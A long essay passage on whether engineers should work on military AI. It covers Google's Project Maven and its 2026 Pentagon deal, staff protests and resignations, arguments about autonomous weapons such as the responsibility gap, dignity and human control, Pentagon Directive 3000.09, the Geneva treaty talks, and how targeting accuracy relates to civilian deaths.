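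So the chance that other firms would replace Google was close to 1. It is harder to say whether they did more harm than Google would have done. Google might have built much the same system if it had stayed, since in 2026 it accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms. Maven's later development into a targeting system therefore doesn't clearly show that the work went to a keener rival, as it would have in George's case.

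The protest changed Google much more than it changed Maven. The pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted almost seven years. It also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018, as Alex Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), although Google lacked some security approvals the contract required. Turner, a research scientist who tried to stop the 2026 deal, quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of what its staff had done in 2018.

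Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

### What the letters of 2026 achieved

OpenAI announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's contained none. The backlash may have caused that difference. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and nobody can separate the effect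 of the staff's objections from that of losing customers.

In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). According to the New York Times report that Turner quotes, the brief added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of military work again. Turner believes it contributed to a snag in the negotiations. If so, the brief helped to delay Google's Pentagon contract, but Google still signed it in April.

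By then hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The signers warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Quartz (2026) adds that they wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees. More than 18 of them held senior posts. News that Google had signed the deal came out on 27 April, as did reports of the letter. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 that night, and writes that the company never announced it to its staff.

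Managers then told employees in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the armed forces. The letter went on to collect about a thousand signatures, which is about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 190,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, compared with about 3.5 per cent in 2018. These percentages understate the later letter's weight a little, because many of its signers build the models that the Pentagon wants, and their names ought to count for more than those of people who sell advertising.

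Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026. The government had just tried to shut Anthropic out of federal business, which nobody had threatened to do to Google over Maven. Google's main competitors had already accepted the same terms. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts eight firms in the Pentagon's May announcement, though other reports list seven. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon could have replaced Google quickly.

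### Alex Turner's campaign

Before he started, Turner had considered how easily Google could replace people who left. He thought it wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, because the work depends on a few stars who are hard to replace. He also expected a large group of stars to break up, since Google could offer the most senior ones retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million each. So he tried to persuade one person, Jeff Dean, who helps lead work on the Gemini models and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons.

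Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a private petition asking Dean to act, and recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind staff who signed the brief for Anthropic. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, which included contract terms that banned targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. It also proposed a review body that would report each year on any cases where managers had overruled it. He had lunch with Dean in March and sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who referred him to their own teams. The teams told him to expect an answer in months, and Google signed the contract before they gave one.

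Throughout March, senior managers had told Turner not to worry because the leadership would never accept such a deal. Staff who believed this had little reason to protest until it was too late.

Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never threatened to resign. He may be right, but Google could also have heard such a threat and decided that a fight with the government would be worse than losing him. Dean left in August, and Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the contract. So the idea that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal remains untested. Turner's account is much better evidence that a company can ignore a well-connected employee who has a careful proposal but no power to hurt it.

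### The departures that followed

In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left because of the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, called his resignation "unavoidable" in a letter to colleagues titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to TechRadar. Mayrhofer is also a tenured professor, and he pointed out that many colleagues depend on Google for their income in a way that he doesn't. He worked out his notice until August but immediately stopped working on any AI system that the deal might cover.

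More people left in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work. Later that month Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over the company's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and later wrote a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

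These resignations drew attention to the contract, but Google kept it. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes someone still at DeepMind, who told the BBC that many employees who believed in the original mission might leave, but "a pipeline of people at the start of the careers" could take their jobs. If that happened, the company would have the same number of engineers but fewer who object, which is a real drawback of resigning.

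Liguori told Bloomberg, according to The Next Web, that management's main answer in April was to encourage staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. In October a spokesperson said that Google reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, has channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. But employees told the BBC that they were afraid to speak. Liguori said her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. If many employees' contracts have such a clause, resignations may inform the public less than admirers of whistleblowers expect.

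### Who is willing to do the work

The chance that a person or firm that refuses will be replaced depends on how many others would say yes. One of the more detailed studies of firms is *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), for which Andrew Bowne, an American military lawyer, interviewed 15 decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the Pentagon. Nearly all discussed ethics, but nobody called the military use of AI an absolute deal-breaker. One person did use that phrase about contract clauses giving the government broad rights to the firm's intellectual property.

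Several start-ups in the study still would not supply technology for killing, even with a person in control. An interviewee at a large firm was happy to provide the equivalent of cars but thought tanks were "probably a different thing". So these executives mostly accepted the Pentagon as a customer, and a minority refused a particular kind of work. The Pentagon could therefore replace a firm that sells translation software very easily, but would find it somewhat harder to replace one that designs autonomous weapons.

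Bowne interviewed only fifteen people, and those who agree to talk to a military lawyer about selling to the military are probably friendlier to it than average. He finished the study three years before the fight over Anthropic. He also concluded that the small group of protesters at Google didn't represent the industry's views, but he had interviewed executives, who may not know what their engineers think.

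There are fewer surveys of engineers. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed American AI professionals and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. They were more willing when the work was humanitarian. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the use of language models on classified networks, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

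Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from petitions and votes by people who had already taken a side. In May 2026, for example, 98 per cent of Communication Workers Union members who voted at Google DeepMind backed a bid for union recognition, but other employees had no vote. Petitions also leave out employees who like the Pentagon contract, and may miss some who hate it but are afraid to sign. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees at each large AI firm would be far more useful for estimating p.

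### Leaving, protesting, organising or staying

Leaving is the only one of these choices certain to end a person's own contribution, but it also requires the greatest sacrifice. Evidence from Google suggests that a few resignations don't change a signed contract, though they may do more when a contract is about to expire. In 2018 Google could satisfy the protesters by not renewing its Maven contract, whereas in May 2026 it would have had to break an agreement with the Pentagon a few days after making it.

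Protesting inside a company is less risky, though people at Microsoft and Cisco have lost their jobs for it. It has worked best when it threatened something managers cared about, such as recruitment in 2018 or ChatGPT's customer base in 2026. Without such a threat, managers can wait for the protest to fade. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Two years later, Google had a bigger military contract.

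A union might last longer than a petition. The workers at DeepMind want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage, and that the leverage they did have came from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

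Google did not agree to recognise the unions. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that decides such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a union official's complaint that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by the start of December supporters expected a vote soon among 1,200 London staff, though other reports put the number at about 1,000.

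Winning the ballot wouldn't give the staff a say over military contracts. When a British employer has to recognise a union against its will, the law normally requires it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could negotiate over anything else only if Google agreed. They could still push for the right to refuse projects, which would be valuable to people like Liguori. But that right does more to protect an engineer's conscience than to protect anyone from a weapon, because the company can give the work to a willing colleague. It would slow a project only if so many people used it that managers couldn't find enough willing staff.

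Staying to influence the work is the hardest choice to judge, because outsiders rarely hear about the projects that insiders prevent. Hassabis prefers it to formal controls. According to Turner, he argued that an independent board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to have a say in decisions from the inside. Turner answers that insiders face the same pressure, have company shares and friendships to protect, and got no binding limit into the Pentagon contract.

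Turner also mentions a counterexample, in which Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently because of its own ethics review. A reviewer can see what a drone is for and object to it, but one reviewing a contract for "any lawful purpose" doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with the model. So people inside a company seem to have more influence over particular weapons than over general models. An engineer on a targeting team may be able to insist on better tests, or on the check for Red Cross symbols that Galliott describes, but someone who trains Gemini can't do the same for a use she will never hear about.

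### Scarce specialists and ordinary engineers

A specialist with rare skills has a better chance of changing something by refusing. If only a handful of people can make a drone recognise vehicles under camouflage, the firm may need a year to replace one of them, and p is low for that year. She should threaten to refuse before the contract is signed or when it comes up for renewal, and ask for something specific that managers could agree to. She can usually find another job, so she risks little by carrying out the threat. But her skill also makes her more useful inside the firm, and if she is the only person on the team who tests for mistakes about civilians, a keener replacement might be worse. She may know the likely candidates, in which case she can judge this better than George, who had only a colleague's word about his rival.

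An ordinary engineer at a large firm is easier to replace. Employers can hire people who have lost jobs elsewhere in the industry, and Laura Nolan says that companies think AI may even replace engineers. For many posts, the chance that someone else will fill them must be close to 1, and the replacement will probably be about as careful as the person who left. Her resignation alone is then very unlikely to save anyone, and she shouldn't ruin her family's finances in the belief that it will. Staying won't save anyone either, so if she thinks the work is wrong and can afford to go, she can leave without making matters worse for the people the weapon is used against. If she can't afford to go, she can ask for a transfer, or she can sign the letter or join the union, where the number of people taking part matters more than their skill.

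## Whether a machine may decide to kill

Many engineers who accept some military work will work on missile defence but not on targeting without human control, which is about where Alex Turner's proposal to Google drew the line. A common reason is that today's software makes too many mistakes, but that reason would no longer apply if the software got good enough. Some people think it would be wrong to build an autonomous weapon even if it chose its targets as well as a careful soldier does. They say that nobody would answer for the deaths, that a machine can't grasp what a life is worth, or that the person who launches the weapon doesn't really control it.

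### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. When a machine does harm, we usually blame whoever built it badly or used it carelessly, because they could have predicted what it would do. Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn, since their makers and operators can't predict their behaviour well enough to be held responsible for it. He was right that these machines are hard to predict. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a learning program extracts patterns from its data and the programmer doesn't really know which patterns it has used.

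Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court would know whom to try. Sparrow's argument about the aircraft goes roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
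2. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could control.
3. The programmers can't control a weapon that makes its own choices, and they may have warned the buyer that it could choose badly.
4. The officer who launched the weapon can't control those choices either.
5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.

It follows that armies may not use such weapons. Sparrow defends the first step by saying that we owe even our enemies enough respect to care whether anyone answers for their deaths, and that an army that doesn't care is treating them like vermin.

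Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander can't fully control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow thinks this is one reason it is wrong to send children to fight, and that autonomous weapons have the same problem.

But we do know whom to blame when children fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. Sending them to fight was itself the crime, so the judges didn't need to decide how much he controlled what each child did. It would be strange if a commander could excuse himself by pointing out how unpredictable his child soldiers were. Similarly, an officer who launches a weapon without a good idea of what it will attack is responsible for taking that risk.

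In Galliott and Forge, Galliott makes much the same reply about designers. He says people who worry about the responsibility gap often make the conditions for responsibility too strict. A designer knows that a weapon could behave erratically, even if this is unlikely, so she can't disclaim responsibility when it does.

Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If the weapon really makes decisions, it is an agent and we can blame it. If it doesn't, the people who wrote its rules and sent it out made the decisions, and we can blame them. The first step doesn't quite follow, because a guard dog decides, in some sense, whom to bite, and we don't hold it morally responsible. But the dog doesn't leave a gap either, since we blame the owner who let it loose.

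Some deaths are still nobody's fault. Suppose the engineers tested the weapon thoroughly, the officer used it exactly as they advised, and it still bombed the surrendering soldiers. In a 2016 article, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that this makes the weapon wrong. They point out that engineers build things to a tolerance, an accepted rate of failure. For example, a city might build a bridge to survive any storm likely to happen in two hundred years. If a worse storm destroys it, people may die even though nobody did wrong, and the city was still right to build it. Simpson and Müller think a weapon should be judged mainly by whether its risks are fair, and in particular whether civilians face more danger than they would if the army fought without it. They conclude that governments have a duty to regulate how firms design and make these weapons.

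Drivers benefit from a bridge, but a villager gets no benefit from an enemy's drone, so the tolerance for weapons should be much stricter. The argument's main point is still right. A well-made shell with a faulty fuse can also kill people without anyone being to blame, and few people think this makes all artillery wrong. The responsibility gap is therefore a poor reason to reject every autonomous weapon, though it is a better reason to reject one that nobody has tested properly.

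It may still be hard to punish anyone. War-crimes prosecutors usually have to show intent or knowledge, so a merely careless officer may go free, and American suppliers have strong protection from lawsuits. Engineers can reduce this problem. Galliott suggests that weapons could keep digital records for tracing responsibility. The army and the supplier would find it much harder to blame each other if there were a record of what the sensors detected, who launched the weapon and which settings they chose.

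### Dignity

Other people object on behalf of those whom the weapon kills, including soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made this objection prominent in 2013. It has four steps:

1. Killing someone without any regard for the worth of their life wrongs them, in addition to the harm of the death itself.
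2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can have that regard.
3. A machine doesn't understand this.
4. When a machine selects a person as a target, no human being considers that person's life before the attack.

So an autonomous weapon wrongs the people it selects and kills, even if it never makes a mistake. The idea has influential supporters. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

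Shells and mines don't understand the value of life either. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner who decides to fire a shell does. But a gunner who shells a wood twenty kilometres away doesn't consider any particular soldier in it. She decides that there are enemy soldiers in the wood and that it is right to attack them. An officer who sends an autonomous drone there can make the same decision. Amanda Sharkey, a British robotics researcher, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons may well offend against dignity, but that other weapons do too.

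A mine is a closer comparison than a shell, because the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it. More than 160 countries joined a 1997 treaty banning mines that target people, although five that border Russia gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. But countries banned these mines mainly because they go on killing farmers and children for decades after a war. The ban gives the dignity argument only a little support, since a mine that switched itself off and never harmed a civilian would have upset far fewer people.

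In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser compared autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but feels nothing for the people he kills. Many people would be uneasy about an army sending him to fight, and the three philosophers think this is because a person who kills should do so for the right reasons. The unease is at least as likely to come from doubt that he would keep following the rules. If we could be certain he would, a civilian would be safer meeting him than meeting a frightened conscript.

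An autonomous weapon offers no chance of mercy. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves describes looking through a telescopic sight and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. An autonomous weapon that worked perfectly would have fired, because the man was a lawful target. But Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Mercy in war is valuable but very unreliable, and it would be hard to justify giving it much weight if machines really did spare more civilians.

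The dignity argument is therefore a real but limited reason not to build weapons that select people. It also applies to some weapons that aren't autonomous. If targeting-support software puts a man on a target list because of his phone records, and an officer approves the strike after glancing at the screen, the officer hasn't given much thought to the value of the man's life either.

### Control

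The argument about control depends on what the person using the weapon knows and can do, so it doesn't require any view about what machines understand:

1. Nobody should authorise an attack without being able to judge whether it is justified.
2. To judge this, a person needs to know roughly what the weapon will hit, where and when. She must also be able to stop it if the facts change, or know that it will finish before they are likely to.
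3. Some autonomous weapons deprive their users of this knowledge or this ability.

So it is wrong to use those weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is too sweeping when it says that users of autonomous weapons likely won't know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". An officer who sends a Harpy drone over an air-defence site knows that it will dive on a radar there, even if she doesn't know which one. She would know far less about what a drone would strike if it searched a whole province for "suspicious vehicles".

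Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, proposed a test for meaningful human control in 2015. The operator must make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Somebody must also have tested the weapon and trained the operator. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers in the Netherlands, suggested in 2018 that the weapon should also respond to the facts that matter morally to the people in charge. If those people would hold fire when children are present, for example, the weapon should too. The two philosophers added that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it.

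Where a weapon is used matters as much as its software. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone mistakes one passer-by in 10,000 for an enemy soldier. If it flies over ten people in a desert, the chance of a wrongful attack is about one in 1,000, but if it flies over 20,000 people in a town, it will make two such mistakes on average. An officer can therefore control the same weapon much better by using it in a small, nearly empty area.

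The longer a weapon can search, the more important it is that someone can call it back, because the situation changes while it searches. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two, and a soldier is unlikely to surrender in that time. A drone that circles for six hours may still be searching after the enemy has withdrawn and the villagers have come home.

Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't guarantee control. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating it approved the attack with about a minute to decide and little evidence beyond what the system showed them. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from a ranked list may be in the same position. She has less control than a captain who switches on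 an autonomous gun for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the American defence think tank CSIS, recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense if control is what matters. It would also mean that engineers couldn't avoid the issue by working only on the software and not on the drone.

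### Three hard cases

The first case is a warship's automatic gun. A missile flying just above the water at 300 metres a second will reach the ship about 67 seconds after it appears on the horizon 20 kilometres away. The gun can hit it only in the last few seconds, which leaves no time for a sailor to approve each burst. The captain who switches the gun on is clearly responsible for it, because he knows it will fire only at fast objects close to his ship and he can switch it off. Shooting down the missile also violates no one's dignity, since it carries no people.

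These guns can still kill people. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's automatic gun shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected and survived. An engineer might reasonably refuse to work on such a gun until it can tell a missile from a piloted plane. But someone who thinks defensive weapons can be justified shouldn't refuse merely because the gun is autonomous.

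The next case is a small attack drone whose pilot picks out a tank and then loses the radio link to jamming, so the drone flies the last 300 metres by itself. At 25 metres a second, this takes 12 seconds. The pilot chose the target, knows what it is and is responsible for the attack. She can't call it off once the link is lost, but the same is true of an artillery shell once it has been fired. None of the three arguments gives an engineer much reason to refuse to build this drone.

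However, what the drone does if it loses sight of the tank matters a great deal. If it looks for another vehicle instead of crashing harmlessly or destroying itself, the pilot may have no idea what it will hit. An engineer could refuse to build a drone that searches for a new target but still build one that doesn't.

The last case is a loitering weapon that circles like the Harpy but searches for people instead of radar. It is the only one of the three to which the dignity argument clearly applies. The control argument also applies strongly, because people are much harder to classify than missiles or tanks. A tank is a military target as long as it can fight, but a soldier stops being one when he drops his rifle and raises his hands. If the weapon fails to recognize the surrender, it may kill him before the officer who launched it finds out. She and her superiors are responsible for taking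 that risk, so there is no complete responsibility gap.

The control argument is weaker where the Ukrainian front is so dangerous that almost everybody there is a soldier, because the officer would know roughly whom the weapon will attack. But wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there, and some Russians have surrendered to Ukrainian drones because a pilot was watching through the camera. An engineer who wants to help Ukraine can also build other weapons that serve much of the same military purpose, for example drones that attack artillery, vehicles and other drones. So she has good reason to refuse to build a weapon that searches for people, even for a country with a just cause.

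### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets the American rules on autonomous weapons, covering their design and development as well as their use. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023), although people sometimes cite it as a ban on autonomous weapons.

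The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can meet this requirement by deciding when and where to launch the weapon, without approving every target. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that whoever authorises or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. In effect, the Pentagon deals with the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to its officers.

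Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The text exempts supervised systems, like the gun in the first case, that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles. It also exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which would cover the jammed drone as long as it doesn't look for a new target. A drone that searches for people would need the review, but the officials could approve it.

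In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 text and ordered a further review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline fell in early September, so some details in the 2023 text may have changed. According to the article, people also routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and fully autonomous systems. An engineer should therefore find out who or what selects the target, rather than rely on her employer's label.

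### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. In August 2026 it recommended that countries allow the rest to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radar stations (ICRC, 2026). A farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, which is much harder for software to establish.

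These proposals fit the three cases well, since they would allow the ship's gun and the jammed drone and forbid the weapon that searches for people. They also answer one of Galliott's objections, that a ban would stop countries from using autonomous weapons against other autonomous weapons. A drone is a machine, so the ICRC's rules would allow another machine to shoot it down.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In March 2026 they still had no agreed definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In September a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines them and affirms the need for meaningful human control. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners complained that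 the text left out weapons designed to strike people directly, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had pushed to weaken it.

In November, a conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding agreement and have a draft by the end of 2027. A Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed a 2028 deadline. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

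But the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The talks ended early on 21 November with an instruction to the experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Countries will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

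According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty answered that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

Russia is partly right, and the ICRC accepts that existing law restricts these weapons. An autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful to use in a town. But existing law doesn't forbid a machine from selecting people as targets if it can make that distinction well enough, and it doesn't specify how much the officer must know before she launches the weapon. The treaty's supporters want new rules on both points. The United States and Russia also make and export many weapons, so they have an interest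 in keeping the rules loose.

### What a maker owes without a treaty

Until at least 2028, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons will limit what a firm may build. A later treaty might not help much, since new rules under the convention bind only the states that accept them. If the United States does not accept them, an American supplier could lawfully keep making weapons that many other countries have banned.

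The history of blinding lasers suggests that engineers would be wrong to treat autonomous weapons as acceptable until governments say otherwise. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes from a long way off. Later that year, before armies had used such lasers widely, countries agreed to ban those designed to cause permanent blindness. The reasons against such a weapon were the same before the ban, and an engineer could have understood them then.

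A treaty would still make it easier to act on those reasons. If every supplier has to follow the same rule, a careful firm doesn't lose the contract to a careless one. Without a rule, if one firm refuses to build a weapon that searches for people, another may take the work, as happened after Google left Project Maven. This makes refusing more costly and less effective, but it doesn't make the weapon any more acceptable.

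The ICRC says new rules would give developers clarity and spare them expensive redesigns. A firm can get some of this benefit now by using the ICRC's proposals as a specification. It could build a drone that recognises vehicles but has no category for people, stays inside an area the officer has marked, and shuts down after twenty minutes. The firm would then have little to change if states meeting in Geneva later agreed on a binding text along the same lines, and even without one, the officer would have a much better idea of what she is launching.

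## Whether AI weapons spare civilians

A firm that followed the Red Cross proposals would never build a weapon that searches for people. Some roboticists and philosophers think this restraint could lead to more deaths. They argue that if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, an engineer who refused to build it would leave civilians in more danger. Whether they are right is mostly a question of fact, and the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran provide some evidence.

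### The humanitarian case

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, began arguing in the 2000s that robotic weapons could spare civilians better than human soldiers do. He started from how people behave in war. When the US Army surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and those who were very angry were more likely to have done so.

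A machine has no friends to avenge and, perhaps more importantly, no life of its own to protect. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and he may die if he waits. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only a robot. Arkin also thinks that stress distorts what people see. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them.

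Arkin thinks an AI weapon only has to follow the laws of war better than people do, and he has supported a moratorium until it can. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against those laws and blocks any that would break them. The hard part is giving the governor the right facts, because it can't enforce a rule against shooting civilians if the weapon can't recognise them.

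Bradley Strawser, one of the three philosophers who imagined the sociopathic soldier, argued in 2010 that commanders can have a duty to use drones. He reasoned that it is wrong to order someone to risk death for no good reason. If a drone can carry out a justified attack as well as a crewed aircraft can, sending a pilot is wrong for the same reason as sending a person to defuse a bomb when a robot could do it. Strawser was writing about drones that people steer, and his argument covers only justified attacks. It fails if the drone is worse than the crewed aircraft at sparing civilians.

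Removing the pilot can protect civilians too. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, where air defences were less likely to hit them. That April they mistook a convoy of refugees near Djakovica for military vehicles and bombed it, killing about 70 people. A drone could have flown lower and watched the convoy for longer without putting a pilot at risk.

Galliott proposes that weapons should recognise protected signs and sites and abort attacks on them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, had given American forces its coordinates, but the crew didn't have the list of protected sites on board and was looking for a building that matched a description. Software that compared the aim point with stored hospital coordinates might have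 prevented the attack. An enemy could exploit such a check by painting red crosses on its ammunition stores, but it can already deceive human pilots that way.

### Why better accuracy may not mean fewer deaths

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 200 are fighters and 9,800 are civilians. A program correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 190 fighters and 490 civilians. The manufacturer could honestly call the program 95 per cent accurate, but only 28 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

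How many civilians the program flags depends on the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. If 9,800 of the 10,000 people were fighters, as might be true along a front line, the same program would flag 9,310 fighters and 10 civilians. A good record at the front is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe in a city.

A careful officer could remove most of the mistakes. If she checked each of the 680 names against separate evidence and was as accurate as the program, about 180 fighters and 25 civilians would remain on the list. But people who work with a machine tend to approve its output and overlook what it leaves out, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If she caught only one mistake in ten, 441 civilians would remain.

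Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, even though their gauges showed it. Students without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the same problems.

Findings from students may not apply to targeting officers, and training may reduce over-reliance on AI. In a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and that this tendency levelled off among those who knew a lot.

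Better targeting can also lead an army to attack more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each on average, or 200 in total. New software halves the deaths per strike, but it also finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 strikes. Those strikes kill 300 civilians, 50% more than before. Total deaths would fall only if the army carried out fewer than 200 strikes.

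The extra strikes might still be worth it if they ended the war sooner or replaced a ground assault that would have killed more people. So the software should be judged by how many civilians die in the whole campaign, compared with how many would have died without it. Armed forces usually advertise the accuracy of each strike, which is much easier to improve.

### Gaza

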